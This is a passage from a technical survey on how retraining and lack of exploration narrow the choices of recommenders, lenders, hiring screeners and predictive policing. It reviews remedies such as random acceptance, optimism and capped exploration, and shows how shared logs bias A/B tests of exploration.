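*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of what retraining adds. It uses phone location data from Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago to simulate where 4,000 to 8,000 residents of each area go to eat. The residents follow their real six-month timetables, repeated to cover three years. On each food trip, the recommender offers up to 20 venues within reach that still have room, and the resident picks one with a probability that depends on its score. The recommender retrains every week on the previous four months of visits.

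Each algorithm also had a control version that was trained only once. The table shows the share of Boston's food venues that no simulated resident had visited in the previous three months, averaged over the last six months.

| How the algorithm ranks venues | Trained once | Retrained weekly | Rise in Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the resident's own past visits | 15.1% | 45.8% | 12.6% |
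| By similarity to venues the resident has visited | 5.1% | 21.0% | 6.2% |
| By the visits of similar residents | 19.3% | 61.8% | 12.6% |
| By where people usually go next | 12.0% | 47.1% | 15.1% |

Across the four cities, 21–71% of venues had no visitors with retraining, compared with 5–30% without it. Weng and colleagues calculate the loop's contribution by dividing the difference between the two shares by the share with retraining. For the third algorithm in Boston, that is (61.8 − 19.3)/61.8, or 69%. The contribution was between 55% and 75% for every algorithm in every city. The Gini coefficient rose much less, which is a good reason to track the share of untried actions separately.

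The losses follow the pattern expected from a short training window without exploration. A venue with no visits in four months drops out of the training data, and the recommender stops suggesting it. Venues in quiet neighbourhoods, which start with few visits, were the most likely to disappear. When the system chose uniformly among the reachable venues in Boston, only 3.0% went unvisited, so distance and capacity limits explain little of the loss.

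Venues lose all their visitors for different reasons under the first and third algorithms. The first sends residents back to their own favourites, which narrows each person's choices. The third sends similar people to the same places. Under the third and fourth algorithms, the overlap between residents' visits was 4.4 to 6.2 times as high as in reality. Both also brought people of different incomes together more often, so a measure of social mixing would have improved while many venues lost all their visitors.

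LightGCN concentrated purchases heavily in the shopping simulation, but it left only 17.8% of Boston's venues unvisited, a smaller share than any of the four main algorithms. This may be because residents in different places can reach different venues, so no single list of 20 can serve everyone. An algorithm's results in one setting are therefore a poor guide to how much it will narrow choices in another.

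Weng and colleagues also tested a remedy that raises the scores of less popular venues for everyone. If ŝ is the algorithm's score and n the number of residents who recently visited the venue, the new score is

(1 − λ)ŝ + λû, where u = 1/log(2 + n)

and both terms are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The bonus resembles the one in an upper-confidence-bound rule, since it is largest for the venues with the least data. With λ as high as possible without losing more than 15% of offline accuracy, the share of unvisited venues in Boston fell by between 54% and 75%.

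A personalised alternative recommended less popular venues to each resident in the same proportion as that resident had visited them in the past. It changed the number of unvisited venues by between −8.7% and +0.9%. Residents had rarely visited less popular venues before, so the corrected lists still contained few of them.

Ordinary offline testing would favour the wrong choices here because it scores agreement with past visits. It measures how much the bonus lowers accuracy, but not whether the bonus keeps venues from dropping out of the recommendations.

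### Which simulations include exploration

Most of these simulations have no deliberate exploration, although their users supply some randomness.

| Simulation | Exploration by the system | How users behave |
|---|---|---|
| Ohsaka and Togashi | None | Their tastes are fixed, and they like whatever the original data says they like |
| Both studies by Barlacchi and colleagues | None | They follow recommendations at a fixed rate and otherwise favour popular and familiar items |
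| Weng and colleagues | None in the main algorithms; uniform choice for comparison in Boston | They always follow recommendations in the main runs and never change their timetables |
| Khritankov and Pilkevich | Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and uniform choice | Their interest in an item changes when they see it |

The last of these, *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021), simulates a single user whose interest in an item rises slightly after each click and falls slightly whenever the user sees the item without clicking. Over 2,000 steps, the user's interests moved steadily away from their starting point under all the rules, including epsilon-greedy at 10%, though much more slowly under uniform choice.

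This is the individual loop from the first section, which better coverage can't stop. In the simulation, only occasional resets of the user's interests limited the effect. If an interest has a 1% chance of a complete reset at each step, its expected strength stays below about 0.5 under the researchers' formula. A strength of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% chance of a click.

None of these studies compares uniform with non-uniform exploration over many generations of a retrained recommender, as Vangara and Egg did over two generations of payment models. The city study comes closest, but it compares no exploration with nothing but exploration, so it doesn't show how many venues a 4% rate would save.

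### What simulations can't show about live platforms

The direction of the effect can depend on how the simulated users choose. Field experiments have also produced conflicting results. Barlacchi and colleagues point to an experiment on a retail site where recommendations increased individual diversity and reduced collective diversity, as in their simulation. But Weng and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on Spotify that found the opposite. Live data are therefore needed to determine which result a particular platform is producing, since a simulation can only show that a mechanism can produce either one.

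The percentages don't carry over to real platforms either. The shopping, music and restaurant simulations each cover between 366 and 8,000 people, so rarely chosen items can drop out of a training window by chance. A platform with millions of users would lose such items more slowly. The simulated venues also can't advertise, and no new ones open. In Boston, fewer venues went unvisited when residents sometimes ignored the recommendations. Few platforms know what their users would have chosen without recommendations.

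A venue with no simulated visitors may still be open, since tens of thousands of other people in the same data kept making their real visits. A narrower range of choices also isn't always a loss, because a system should stop showing the neglected items if they really are worse. These simulations infer what users want from past behaviour and have no separate measure of how good each item is, so their results can't show whether dropping an item was justified.

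A platform can still use the control from the city study. Engineers can keep the first generation's model, run it on the cases each later model handles, and compare the range of actions the two would choose. If the newer model's range keeps shrinking while the older one's stays constant on the same cases, then retraining caused the narrowing, rather than a change in users or in the catalogue.

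## Exploring when a refusal hides the outcome

The recommenders in the previous section learned something from every decision because they always showed some item. A lender or employer that rejects someone sees no outcome. A court sees whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases the defendant. Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that appear only for the people or cases a system accepts.

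### Why a fixed threshold leaves wrong refusals uncorrected

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, measure a lender's average gain per applicant as

E[π(x) (P(repays | x) − c)],

where π(x) is the probability of accepting an applicant with features x and c is the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even. If c is 0.7, a repaid loan earns 0.3 units, a default costs 0.7, and a refusal counts as zero. A lender who knew every applicant's repayment probability would do best to accept everyone above 70% and refuse everyone else. Real lenders apply the same threshold to a model's estimates.

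Suppose the model puts 10,000 applicants a year below the threshold. It is right about 9,000 of them, who would repay 55% of the time. The other 1,000 belong to a group that would repay 85% of the time, but the model estimates 60%. The lender forgoes 150 units a year by refusing this group, and it never collects the repayment data that could correct the estimate. In the same way, a greedy system that underrates an action stops taking it and so never collects the data that would correct its error.

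Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender who starts with too strict a rule never reaches the best one if retraining never turns a refusal into an acceptance. Some learning methods never do this once the model makes no errors on the accepted cases. Others still can, by extrapolating. A logistic regression fitted to borrowers with credit scores above 650 also gives a prediction for a score of 600, but the lender has no data to check that prediction.

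One simulation tested how well extrapolation works by drawing 10,000 credit scores from a simulated population, collecting repayments only above an initial threshold, and fitting a logistic regression. Initial thresholds of 650 or higher led to essentially useless lending decisions, while lower ones could lead to nearly optimal decisions. The sample was large enough to rule out a shortage of data as the cause of the poor decisions.

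### A counterexample with an unchanging population

Some of the feedback loops described in the first section change the applicants themselves. The study of such effects is called performative prediction. Its best-known result, from 2020, is that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the population reacts weakly enough to the model. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, where ε measures how strongly the population reacts to the model, β how sensitive the training loss is to changes in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten retrainings shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

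That result assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly retraining can go without this assumption, even if the population doesn't react at all:

1. Each applicant has a single feature x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. All of them would repay.
2. The model has a single parameter θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and predicts a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The lender accepts anyone with a prediction of at least 50%.
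3. If the lender saw every outcome, the average training loss would be 0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)). This rises over the whole range, so retraining would set θ to 0. The prediction would then be 50% for everyone, and the lender would accept everyone.
4. If θ starts anywhere above 0, the lender accepts only applicants with x = +1. They all repay, and their average loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises. Retraining on the accepted cases therefore pushes θ all the way to B.

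With B at 5, the final model predicts a 99.3% chance of repayment for the accepted group and 0.7% for the refused group. Its loss over the whole population is 4.51, compared with 0.69 for θ = 0, but it looks excellent on the accepted cases, where its loss is only 0.007.

The example is artificial because the model has no intercept and so can't represent both groups repaying. Adding an intercept a would fix that, but it wouldn't stop the refusals. The accepted cases would determine only a + θ, while the refused group's score is a − θ. Ordinary gradient descent would change a and θ by equal amounts, so the refused group's score would stay where it started.

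### Accepting some applicants at random

The most direct remedy is to give every applicant some chance of acceptance. Kilbertus and colleagues call this an exploring policy, and note that it doesn't strictly need randomness, since accepting every nth applicant can also work. Their method has four steps:

1. Deploy a rule that gives everyone a positive probability of acceptance, and log that probability.
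2. Correct for uneven acceptance with propensity weighting.
3. Adjust the rule in small steps to increase its estimated gain, with an optional penalty if acceptance rates differ between groups.
4. Deploy the new rule and repeat.

They also propose a "semi-logistic" rule, which avoids randomly refusing applicants with favourable scores. It accepts everyone with a score s of at least zero, and accepts the others with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This probability is almost 50% just below the threshold, so the rule explores heavily there, but it falls to about 27% at a score of −1 and 5% at −3.

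In the lending example above, suppose the lender accepts a random 5% of the 10,000 applicants below the threshold. Of these 500 loans, 50 go to the underrated group. About 210 of the 500 borrowers default, and the lender loses about 60 units overall. But the group's observed repayment rate is about 85%, with a standard error of five percentage points, so it is three standard errors above the threshold. If the lender then lends to the whole group, it earns 150 units a year.

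Kilbertus and colleagues tested their rules on records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, with release as the decision and rearrest within two years as the bad outcome. A fixed threshold did slightly better at first. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring rules had the higher average gain, counting the losses from exploring. They also consistently had smaller differences in release rates between white and other defendants. The simulation treated the dataset as complete, although the original records probably had selective labels too.

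### Optimism about uncertain applicants

Random acceptance spends many loans on people who are very likely to default. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, instead look for applicants about whom the model could easily be wrong:

1. Train a base model on the outcomes of accepted applicants.
2. From each new batch, take the applicants the base model would refuse, and pick a random share of them.
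3. Make a copy of the model and train it further on the log plus the picked applicants, labelled as if they had repaid.
4. Accept everyone to whom the copy gives at least a 50% chance of repayment.
5. Discard the invented labels and log the real outcomes.

An invented label has a large effect only where real data are scarce. Suppose a model predicts an applicant's chance of repaying from the share of similar past borrowers who repaid. If one of three repaid, adding an invented repayment makes it two of four, or 50%, and the applicant gets the loan. If 10 of 30 repaid, it becomes 11 of 31, or 35%, and the lender refuses. The lender therefore stops wrongly accepting similar applicants as their defaults accumulate in the data.

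In tests on data about incomes, bank marketing and handwritten digits, the method matched or beat greedy choice, epsilon-greedy with a falling exploration rate, and an upper-confidence-bound rule for neural networks. Among applicants the base model would have refused, the method was three to five times as likely to accept good ones as bad ones.

The theoretical guarantee holds only when no applicant's repayment probability is close to 50%, and it requires different settings from those used in the tests. Pacchiano and colleagues also assume that outcomes arrive immediately. Real loans take months or years to repay, so a lender could approve many similar applicants before seeing the first default. The log also has gaps, because the method never accepts applicants whom the optimistic copy refuses.

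### A cap on bad acceptances

A lender may want a firm limit on losses in every round. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, set a maximum share α of accepted applicants who may turn out badly, and build the exploration around it:

1. Divide applicants into familiar types, for which the log has enough outcomes, and unfamiliar ones.
2. Train a model on the familiar types, weighted to match their share of all applicants. Require its share of bad acceptances to stay below a stricter limit α₁. The lender can also limit the difference in acceptance rates between groups.
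3. Use the model to decide on the familiar applicants. If it accepts n of them, accept another n(α − α₁)/(1 − α) of the unfamiliar ones.
4. Choose these at random, giving everyone some chance but favouring applicants the model rates highly. To explore fairly, also favour groups that make up a large share of the unfamiliar applicants.
5. Log the outcomes, and treat a type as familiar once the log has enough of them.

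If α is 15%, α₁ is 7.5% and the model accepts 1,000 applicants, the lender can accept 88 more. At most 75 of the first 1,000 default, so even if all 88 default, there are at most 163 defaults among 1,088 loans, which is 15%. The formal guarantee requires more applicants per round as the number of distinct types grows, so it is weak when applicants have many features.

They tested the method on census data for about 251,000 Californians, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for repayment. Accepting a good applicant earned 200, and accepting a bad one lost 500. The last column shows the gap between white and Black applicants in the share of good applicants accepted.

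| Method | Revenue per round | Bad acceptances | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped exploration, no fairness limits | 71,500 | 15% | 8 points |
| Capped exploration, both fairness limits | 74,100 | 15% | 6 points |
| Retraining with limits but no exploration | 71,100 | 14% | 11 points |
| The method of Kilbertus and colleagues | 44,900 | 12% | 9 points |
| Training on everyone's outcomes | 75,700 | 14% | 12 points |

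The revenue figures for capped exploration have standard errors of about 12,000, so they don't show that exploring earned more than not exploring. On a smaller German credit dataset, the method of Kilbertus and colleagues earned slightly more than capped exploration with both fairness limits (9,700 against 8,800), but 24% of its acceptances were bad, compared with 11% for capped exploration. Keswani and colleagues also raised α₁ over time, using a formula that allows no exploration from round 32 of 40 in the census test.

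### Worst-case bounds without extra acceptances

Valdrighi and colleagues try to keep the model accurate without accepting anyone extra. They use real outcomes for accepted applicants and a range of possible repayment probabilities, from l to u, for refused ones. To find the range, they assume that the probability changes by at most L for each unit of difference in the features. If applicants one unit away repaid 70% of the time and L is 0.15, the range is 55% to 85%. The training loss for a refused applicant is then

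ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ)),

where ℓ₀ is the loss if the applicant would default and Δ the additional loss if the applicant would repay. This is a smoothed version of the worst loss within the range, and never less than the true expected loss.

In the counterexample, the method sets θ to about 0.105, which is far better than 5, even if the range is 0% to 100%. But the remaining error, which comes from the smoothing, still puts the refused group's prediction at 47%, so the lender keeps refusing 90% of applicants. If the lower bound l is above about 11%, θ falls to 0 and the lender accepts everyone.

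In a lending simulation with 400 retrainings, the method came closer than competing methods to a model trained on everyone's outcomes. The average range for refused applicants narrowed to between 16% and 24%, well below the 50% threshold. Most refusals were therefore probably right, so the simulation provides little evidence about whether the method helps people who were wrongly refused. A lender can't learn L from accepted cases alone. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants, so even this method may need some exploration.

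### When the lender should stop

Exploration that is worthwhile for society may not be profitable for the lender. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, derives the best policy when all applicants look alike and share an unknown repayment rate. The lender values each decision at γ times the one before it. Under the best policy, the lender accepts applicants as long as the expected total gain is positive, then permanently refuses everyone. The policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate and less remains to be learned.

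Suppose the lender breaks even at 70% and considers every repayment rate equally likely at the start. The first loan then has a 50% chance of repayment and an expected loss of 0.2. If γ is 0.99, lending until the first default has an expected total gain of 0.43, so the first loan is worth making. If γ is 0.8, all later gains would be worth at most 0.18, even if the first loan revealed the true rate exactly. That is less than the expected loss of 0.2, so the lender should never make the first loan.

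A run of early defaults can lead a lender to rationally stop lending to a group that is creditworthy. If the lender instead cares about the average gain over an unlimited future, the best policy always keeps some chance of acceptance. Both calculations assign a refusal a value of zero. Wei points out that its true value is unknowable because nobody sees the outcome, although it is probably negative for the applicant.

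### Choosing whom to interview

Exploring through interviews costs less than exploring through loans. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company, made from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their applications alone, and only 10% of the interviews led to a hire.

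The researchers compared the recruiters with two algorithms that predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. The supervised algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploring algorithm used an upper confidence bound, which favours applicants the model is uncertain about. About 13% of all applicants were Black or Hispanic.

| Who chose the applicants | Estimated share hired after an interview | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen |
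|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Supervised algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring algorithm chose more Black and Hispanic applicants because the log contained less information about people like them. It had no instruction to increase diversity, and it still chose more of these applicants without access to data on race, ethnicity or gender.

The algorithms often chose people whom the recruiters had not interviewed, so Li and colleagues used three methods to deal with the missing outcomes:

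- Among people who did get an interview, they checked whether high scores went with hiring. They did for both algorithms, while the recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship with hiring.
- They used propensity weighting, based on each applicant's estimated chance of an interview. This produced the hiring shares in the table. It assumes that recruiters had no important information missing from the data. They never met the applicants at this stage, but they could see the name of a university where the researchers used only its ranking.
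- They used the fact that the company assigned applicants at random to strict or lenient screeners. Among people who got an interview only because their screener was lenient, those with high exploring scores were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

The three methods agree, so the company was probably overlooking good applicants. But the study used old records, so the exploring algorithm could learn only from the applicants it chose whom the company had also interviewed. A live system would have learned about its other choices too. Hiring decisions also reflect the company's own judgement, which may be biased, and the study had later performance ratings for only a few people.

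### Where to send the police

Police records have a similar gap, which causes the policing feedback loop described in the previous section. Ensign and four co-authors model two areas, one where a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime and one where it has an 11% chance. If the police choose areas in proportion to recorded crimes, the second area eventually gets all the patrols, whereas a split in proportion to those chances would give it 52%. This happens slowly in this simple model, as it did for A and B in that section.

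The effect was much faster in a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland. In the simulation, old records gradually disappeared, and one area had 3.69 crimes a day while the other had 2.82. Within 1,000 simulated days, the first area was getting nearly all the patrols instead of the 57% that matched its share of the crime.

To correct for this, each crime that a patrol discovers is kept with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but one gets 90% of the patrols and so records 90 crimes while the other records 10. Keeping 10% of the first area's records and 90% of the second's leaves nine from each. Propensity weighting has the same effect without deleting data. Crimes that residents report don't need this correction because the reports don't depend on where the patrols went.

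The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial system, and with the correction it fluctuated around the right split. But they assume that recorded crime reflects true crime. If officers record the same behaviour more often in one neighbourhood than in another, correcting for the number of patrols won't remove the bias. The correction also works only if every area gets some patrols.

### Who bears the cost

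The earlier objection, that exploration gives one person a worse decision for the benefit of others, is more serious for some decisions than for others. An exploratory interview takes a few hours of the applicant's time, though it may also take a place from someone else. An exploratory loan can end in a default that damages the borrower's credit record. If a court releases a defendant at random, the defendant may harm someone who had no say in the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues consider releasing defendants by coin flip unethical and think the use of chance in criminal justice needs a wider debate.

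Random refusals are harder to defend than random acceptances. Loan applicants would probably agree to an extra chance of approval, but few would agree to a chance of being refused a loan they qualified for. Random refusals may also be illegal. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons for the decision, and a random draw would be hard to present as one. Exploration aimed at particular groups carries a different legal risk. Li and colleagues note that interview quotas by race or gender often face legal challenges, and they consider it an advantage that their algorithm doesn't need quotas.

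A system without exploration also harms people, but that harm isn't recorded. In the lending example, the fixed threshold turns away 850 people a year in the underrated group who would have repaid their loans. Exploration causes about 210 visible defaults in one year and can end those refusals. A lender who counts only the defaults will conclude that exploring does more harm.

These totals don't settle the dispute, because the people who default are mostly not the people who benefit. A borrower's consent also means little if the lender hides its doubts about repayment. A lender can reduce the harm by exploring only through approving people it would otherwise refuse, limiting how many it approves this way, and telling them about the risk. It can also start with smaller loans, although someone who repays a small loan might not repay a large one.

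## Testing whether exploration pays

An ordinary A/B test can make exploration look worse than it is. It randomly assigns users or payments to two versions of a system and compares the results. If only one version explores, any harm from exploring falls on its group alone. But both versions usually train on a single log that includes the results of exploration, so both groups benefit and the comparison doesn't measure that benefit. Some researchers call this shared-data interference symbiosis bias.

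### A test that picks the wrong system

Suppose the current model in the running example wrongly rates B above A. A company tests a greedy system against an epsilon-greedy one with ε at 4%, giving each 100,000 decisions per generation. In the first generation both systems mostly take B, and the greedy system does slightly better. But the epsilon-greedy system also logs 1,000 rows for A, which are almost always enough to show that A is better. The results in later generations depend on which models train on those rows.

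| | Greedy successes | Epsilon-greedy successes | Greedy system's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 88,000 | 87,660 | 340 |
| Each later generation, shared log | 90,000 | 89,580 | 420 |
| Each later generation, separate logs | 88,000 | 89,580 | −1,580 |

Over ten generations, the greedy system finishes 4,120 successes ahead when the systems share a log and 13,880 behind when each has its own. More traffic wouldn't correct the misleading shared-log result, because a lead of 420 successes is already about three standard errors.

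With a shared log, the greedy system would also lead by 420 successes if its model had rated A best from the start. The test therefore measures only the successes lost to exploration. The benefit of exploration depends on how often a greedy system would get stuck on B, which cannot be estimated from a shared log. If the chance of getting stuck is q, the greedy system loses an average of 2,000q successes per generation, so exploration yields a net gain when q is above 21%.

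Sharing a log can also hide a weakness of non-uniform exploration. On its own, softmax at a temperature of 0.005 would fail to detect the rise in D's success rate from 60% to 93% described earlier, and would have about 2,800 fewer successes per generation than epsilon-greedy. If the two rules shared a log, both models would be trained on epsilon-greedy's rows for D, which show the improvement, and softmax would have about 200 more successes than epsilon-greedy.

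### When a shared log gives the right answer

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) works out when such a test picks the better algorithm. In its model, two users arrive at each of T steps, one for each algorithm, and both algorithms choose using all past results. The better algorithm is the one that would have lower regret if it alone served every user.

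A greedy algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T when it runs alone. When it shares data with a standard upper-confidence-bound rule, or with an epsilon-greedy rule that explores less over time, its regret stays below a constant however long the test runs. The exploring algorithm's regret still grows at least as fast as the logarithm of T. The test therefore makes the greedy algorithm look better, although the exploring one would do far better if the company deployed it to everyone.

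The greedy algorithm can't correct an underrated action by itself, as described earlier, but a partner that keeps taking the best action supplies the missing rows. Li and colleagues prove that any partner will do if it almost always takes the best action more than

(4/Δ²) log T times,

where Δ is the gap between the two best actions. In the running example Δ is 0.02, so with T at 100,000 the partner would need about 115,000 rows for A, which is more than it could collect. The guarantee thus covers only much longer tests, but the example above shows that 1,000 rows can be enough to reverse a result.

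The test gives the right answer when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much. The losses from excessive exploration come from the algorithm's own choices, and sharing data doesn't remove them. Li and colleagues prove this for families of epsilon-greedy and upper-confidence-bound rules. In the running example, epsilon-greedy loses 420 successes with ε at 4% and 1,050 with ε at 10%, whether or not the two systems share a log.

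Even when both rules explore, the result can be wrong if one of them explores too little. With ε at 0.1%, a system that favours B would log only about 25 rows for A in a generation, and an estimate from those rows would have about a 35% chance of still ranking A below B. Sharing a log with a system that explores more would hide this problem.

Sharing data can make a test more reliable. In simulations comparing two upper-confidence-bound rules, the better rule won a single test more often when the two shared data, probably because both then had the same lucky or unlucky results. When one version of Thompson sampling started with less accurate beliefs than the other, sharing made the test less reliable because the shared data helped correct those beliefs. The better version still won more often than not.

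Shared-data interference also occurs on real platforms. Li and colleagues describe a field experiment by Brennan and colleagues in which one group of users was shown more new content. Users in the control group also began to consume more new content, although their algorithm had not changed. Brennan and colleagues assigned whole countries to each group, so influence between friends is unlikely to explain much of the effect.

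The theory assumes that all users have the same preferences. The more a model depends on each user's own history, the less one group's data can help the other. A payment processor that trains a single model for everyone is therefore more exposed to this spillover between groups than a recommender with highly personalized predictions.

### A warning sign as traffic increases

A company often doesn't know whether one of its systems explores too little. Li and colleagues suggest a check that fits the common practice of introducing a new system gradually:

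1. Give each system half the traffic and see which has the higher average reward.
2. Increase the apparent winner's share of the traffic in stages, and record the average reward over both groups together.
3. If the combined average falls, suspect that the winner was relying on the other system's exploration.

If the loser merely explored too much, giving it less traffic should keep raising the combined average.

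They simulated the check with two actions that succeed 80% and 20% of the time. The greedy algorithm had lower regret per decision than the upper-confidence-bound rule at every traffic share. The combined regret rose sharply only when the greedy algorithm had about 96% of the traffic, which left the other rule about eight of the 200 decisions. This warning comes too late to protect users during the rollout. On a large site, even 1% of the traffic might supply enough exploration to delay the warning until the exploring system shuts down.

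The check can also miss the problem completely. In the simulation, each traffic share starts with an empty log, but companies usually keep their data from one stage to the next. In the running example, the shared log would already have shown that A is best, so the combined success rate would rise steadily to 90% as the greedy system took over, without any warning. The harm would come later, when a new action arrived or an old one improved. A company can make the check more informative by introducing new actions at every stage. It also has to account for seasonal changes, since the stages run at different times.

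### Separate logs and weighted training

The simplest remedy is to train each model only on its own group's data. Vangara and Egg did this for their second generation of payment models, which let them detect a difference between the two rules' logs. However, each model then has less data, and the company has to train and store two sets of models. If the exploring group is small, its model may have too little data to perform well, even if exploration would be worthwhile at full scale.

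*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) proposes weighting the shared log instead. An extra model estimates G(x), the probability that a row with features x came from the treatment group. If p is the treatment group's share of users, each row is weighted by G(x)/p when training the treatment model and by (1 − G(x))/(1 − p) when training the control model.

In the first generation of the example above, all rows for A come from the exploring group, so they get a weight of 2 in the exploring system's model and 0 in the greedy system's. Rows for B are almost equally common in both groups, so they get a weight close to 1 in both models. This way, each model learns from the other group's rows only where its own system would have collected similar ones.

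Si simulated a video platform that tests two ways of combining predicted finishing rates with predicted viewing times. The table shows errors in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points, across 100 simulated tests. The last column comes from tests in which both groups used identical settings, so about 5% should have shown a significant difference.

| Training during the test | Average error, 50% treated | Standard deviation, 50% treated | Average error, 20% treated | Standard deviation, 20% treated | False positives |
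|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared log | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 4% |
| No retraining | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Separate logs | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 2.0 | 94% |
| Weighted training | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Separate logs produced so many false positives because two models trained on different data differ by chance, even when their settings are identical. The usual standard error counts only the variation between users, and in this simulation it was about 0.1 points, while the estimates varied by 1.5 points. Other outcomes had fewer false positives, but the rate with separate logs was still at least 60%.

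Weighted training did better, but it is risky for testing exploration. Suppose the extra model is slightly wrong and gives the rows for A a weight of 0.1 instead of 0 when training the greedy system's model. If that model estimates each action's success rate separately, it would still estimate A's at 90%, because all of A's rows have the same small weight. The greedy system would then switch to A and benefit from the other group's exploration. Si's simulation compared two ranking formulas, so it didn't test this case.

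Stopping all retraining also prevents the systems from sharing data, but then exploration cannot improve a model. Alternating the two systems over time still lets the greedy system train on data the exploring system has just collected. An off-policy estimate can evaluate a fixed policy, but it cannot measure the value of data that nobody has collected yet.

### A reference model for advertising auctions

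Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, tested ways of sharing data in a live advertising system. Their company bids for advertising space, and its log gains a training row only when it wins an auction. A model therefore affects the log through both the advertisement it picks and the price it bids. They measured the interference in three stages:

1. Give the new model all the traffic for two days and train it only on its own data. This version becomes the reference.
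2. Split the traffic equally between the old model and the reference for two days, with no retraining, to produce a mixed log.
3. Train new models on the mixed log in different ways, then run them alongside the reference for three days, with 20% of the traffic each.

The best way of sharing is the one whose results come closest to the reference, even if another earns more. Two of the models were trained on filtered logs, which keep a row from the old model only if the new model would have made a similar decision. One filter removed rows where the new model would have bid less. The other allowed moderate differences in both the bid and the ad's ranking.

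The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference, 9.73 for the model trained on the whole shared log, and 10.74 for the one trained on separate data. The filtered models came closer to the reference, at 20.02 and 24.94. But the test covered one advertiser for three days and the 95% intervals overlap, so the results don't reliably show which method is best. For example, the interval is 13.33 to 32.16 for the reference and 7.08 to 16.59 for the model trained on separate data.

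A loose filter would also fail in the running example. If the greedy system's model ranks A second of four, a filter that accepts anything in the top half would keep the exploring group's rows for A. Only a filter that requires the model's first choice would remove them. The three-stage method is also expensive, because it initially gives all the traffic to a new model. Oh and colleagues expected to lose revenue, so they limited the test to one advertiser.

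### Splitting users and videos together

On a video platform, exploration can help a new video find an audience. An ordinary A/B test can't measure this benefit because both groups choose from the same videos, so a video that becomes popular through exploration also becomes popular in the control group.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this problem on a large Google short-video platform by assigning both users and videos to separate groups. Each group had 5% of the users and its own 5% of the videos. The shares have to match, since 5% of users exploring the whole catalogue would hardly change it. The researchers often assigned all of a creator's videos to the same group, so that one video's success couldn't help another by the same creator in the other group.

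The control group used the normal recommender without deliberate exploration. The treatment group's recommender reserved some positions for new or rarely watched videos that resembled what the user had watched before. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it could no longer appear in these positions and had to compete normally for the others. Su and colleagues counted only the interactions after that point.

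| Positive interactions after exploration | Period | Change in the number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration thus produced major successes as well as minor ones. The gap between the groups kept widening, partly because creators in the treatment group made more videos that found an audience. However, about 50% more videos passed each of the three-month thresholds, which implies that the videos passing them received roughly 50% more interactions in total. Unless users became far more active, other videos must have lost interactions.

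In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues measured how the number of available videos affects users. For each user in the treatment groups, they removed a fixed random selection of videos but kept the number of candidates for ranking the same. The number of satisfied daily users fell. The fall was larger when they removed more videos, and it grew over time.

They infer from the two tests that exploration makes users more satisfied by widening the range of videos that can reach an audience. Neither test measured the whole sequence from exploration to satisfaction. Removing random videos can take away a user's favourites, whereas exploration adds videos that few people have seen. They acknowledge that the benefit of adding more could also level off.

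#### Better training data

Su and colleagues also tested directly whether exploration data improve a model. Both groups in an ordinary test could share this benefit, but the test can still miss it because an exploring group of 1% to 5% of users may supply too little data to change the model. The researchers therefore kept the logs of an exploring group and a non-exploring group separate and trained a model on each. They then ran both models in the same system without exploration, so that any difference had to come from the models.

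The exploring group used a form of Thompson sampling based on five versions of the ranking model. The model trained on that group's log made less uncertain predictions and satisfied users better, and its advantage grew over three months. This is strong evidence that exploration can be worthwhile because it improves training data. The result is compatible with the one at Adyen, where a log from non-uniform exploration produced a worse model than one from uniform exploration, because the Google experiment compared non-uniform exploration with no exploration.

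### What exploration cost on YouTube

Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Online Matching*, measured how much a related system reduced user engagement on YouTube. Online Matching groups users by their interests and explores only videos that suit each group, using an upper-confidence-bound rule and continuously updated estimates. In one experiment, they divided about ten million recent videos into ten parts and let 6% of users explore one part. More videos reached an audience, and engagement fell by only 0.05%.

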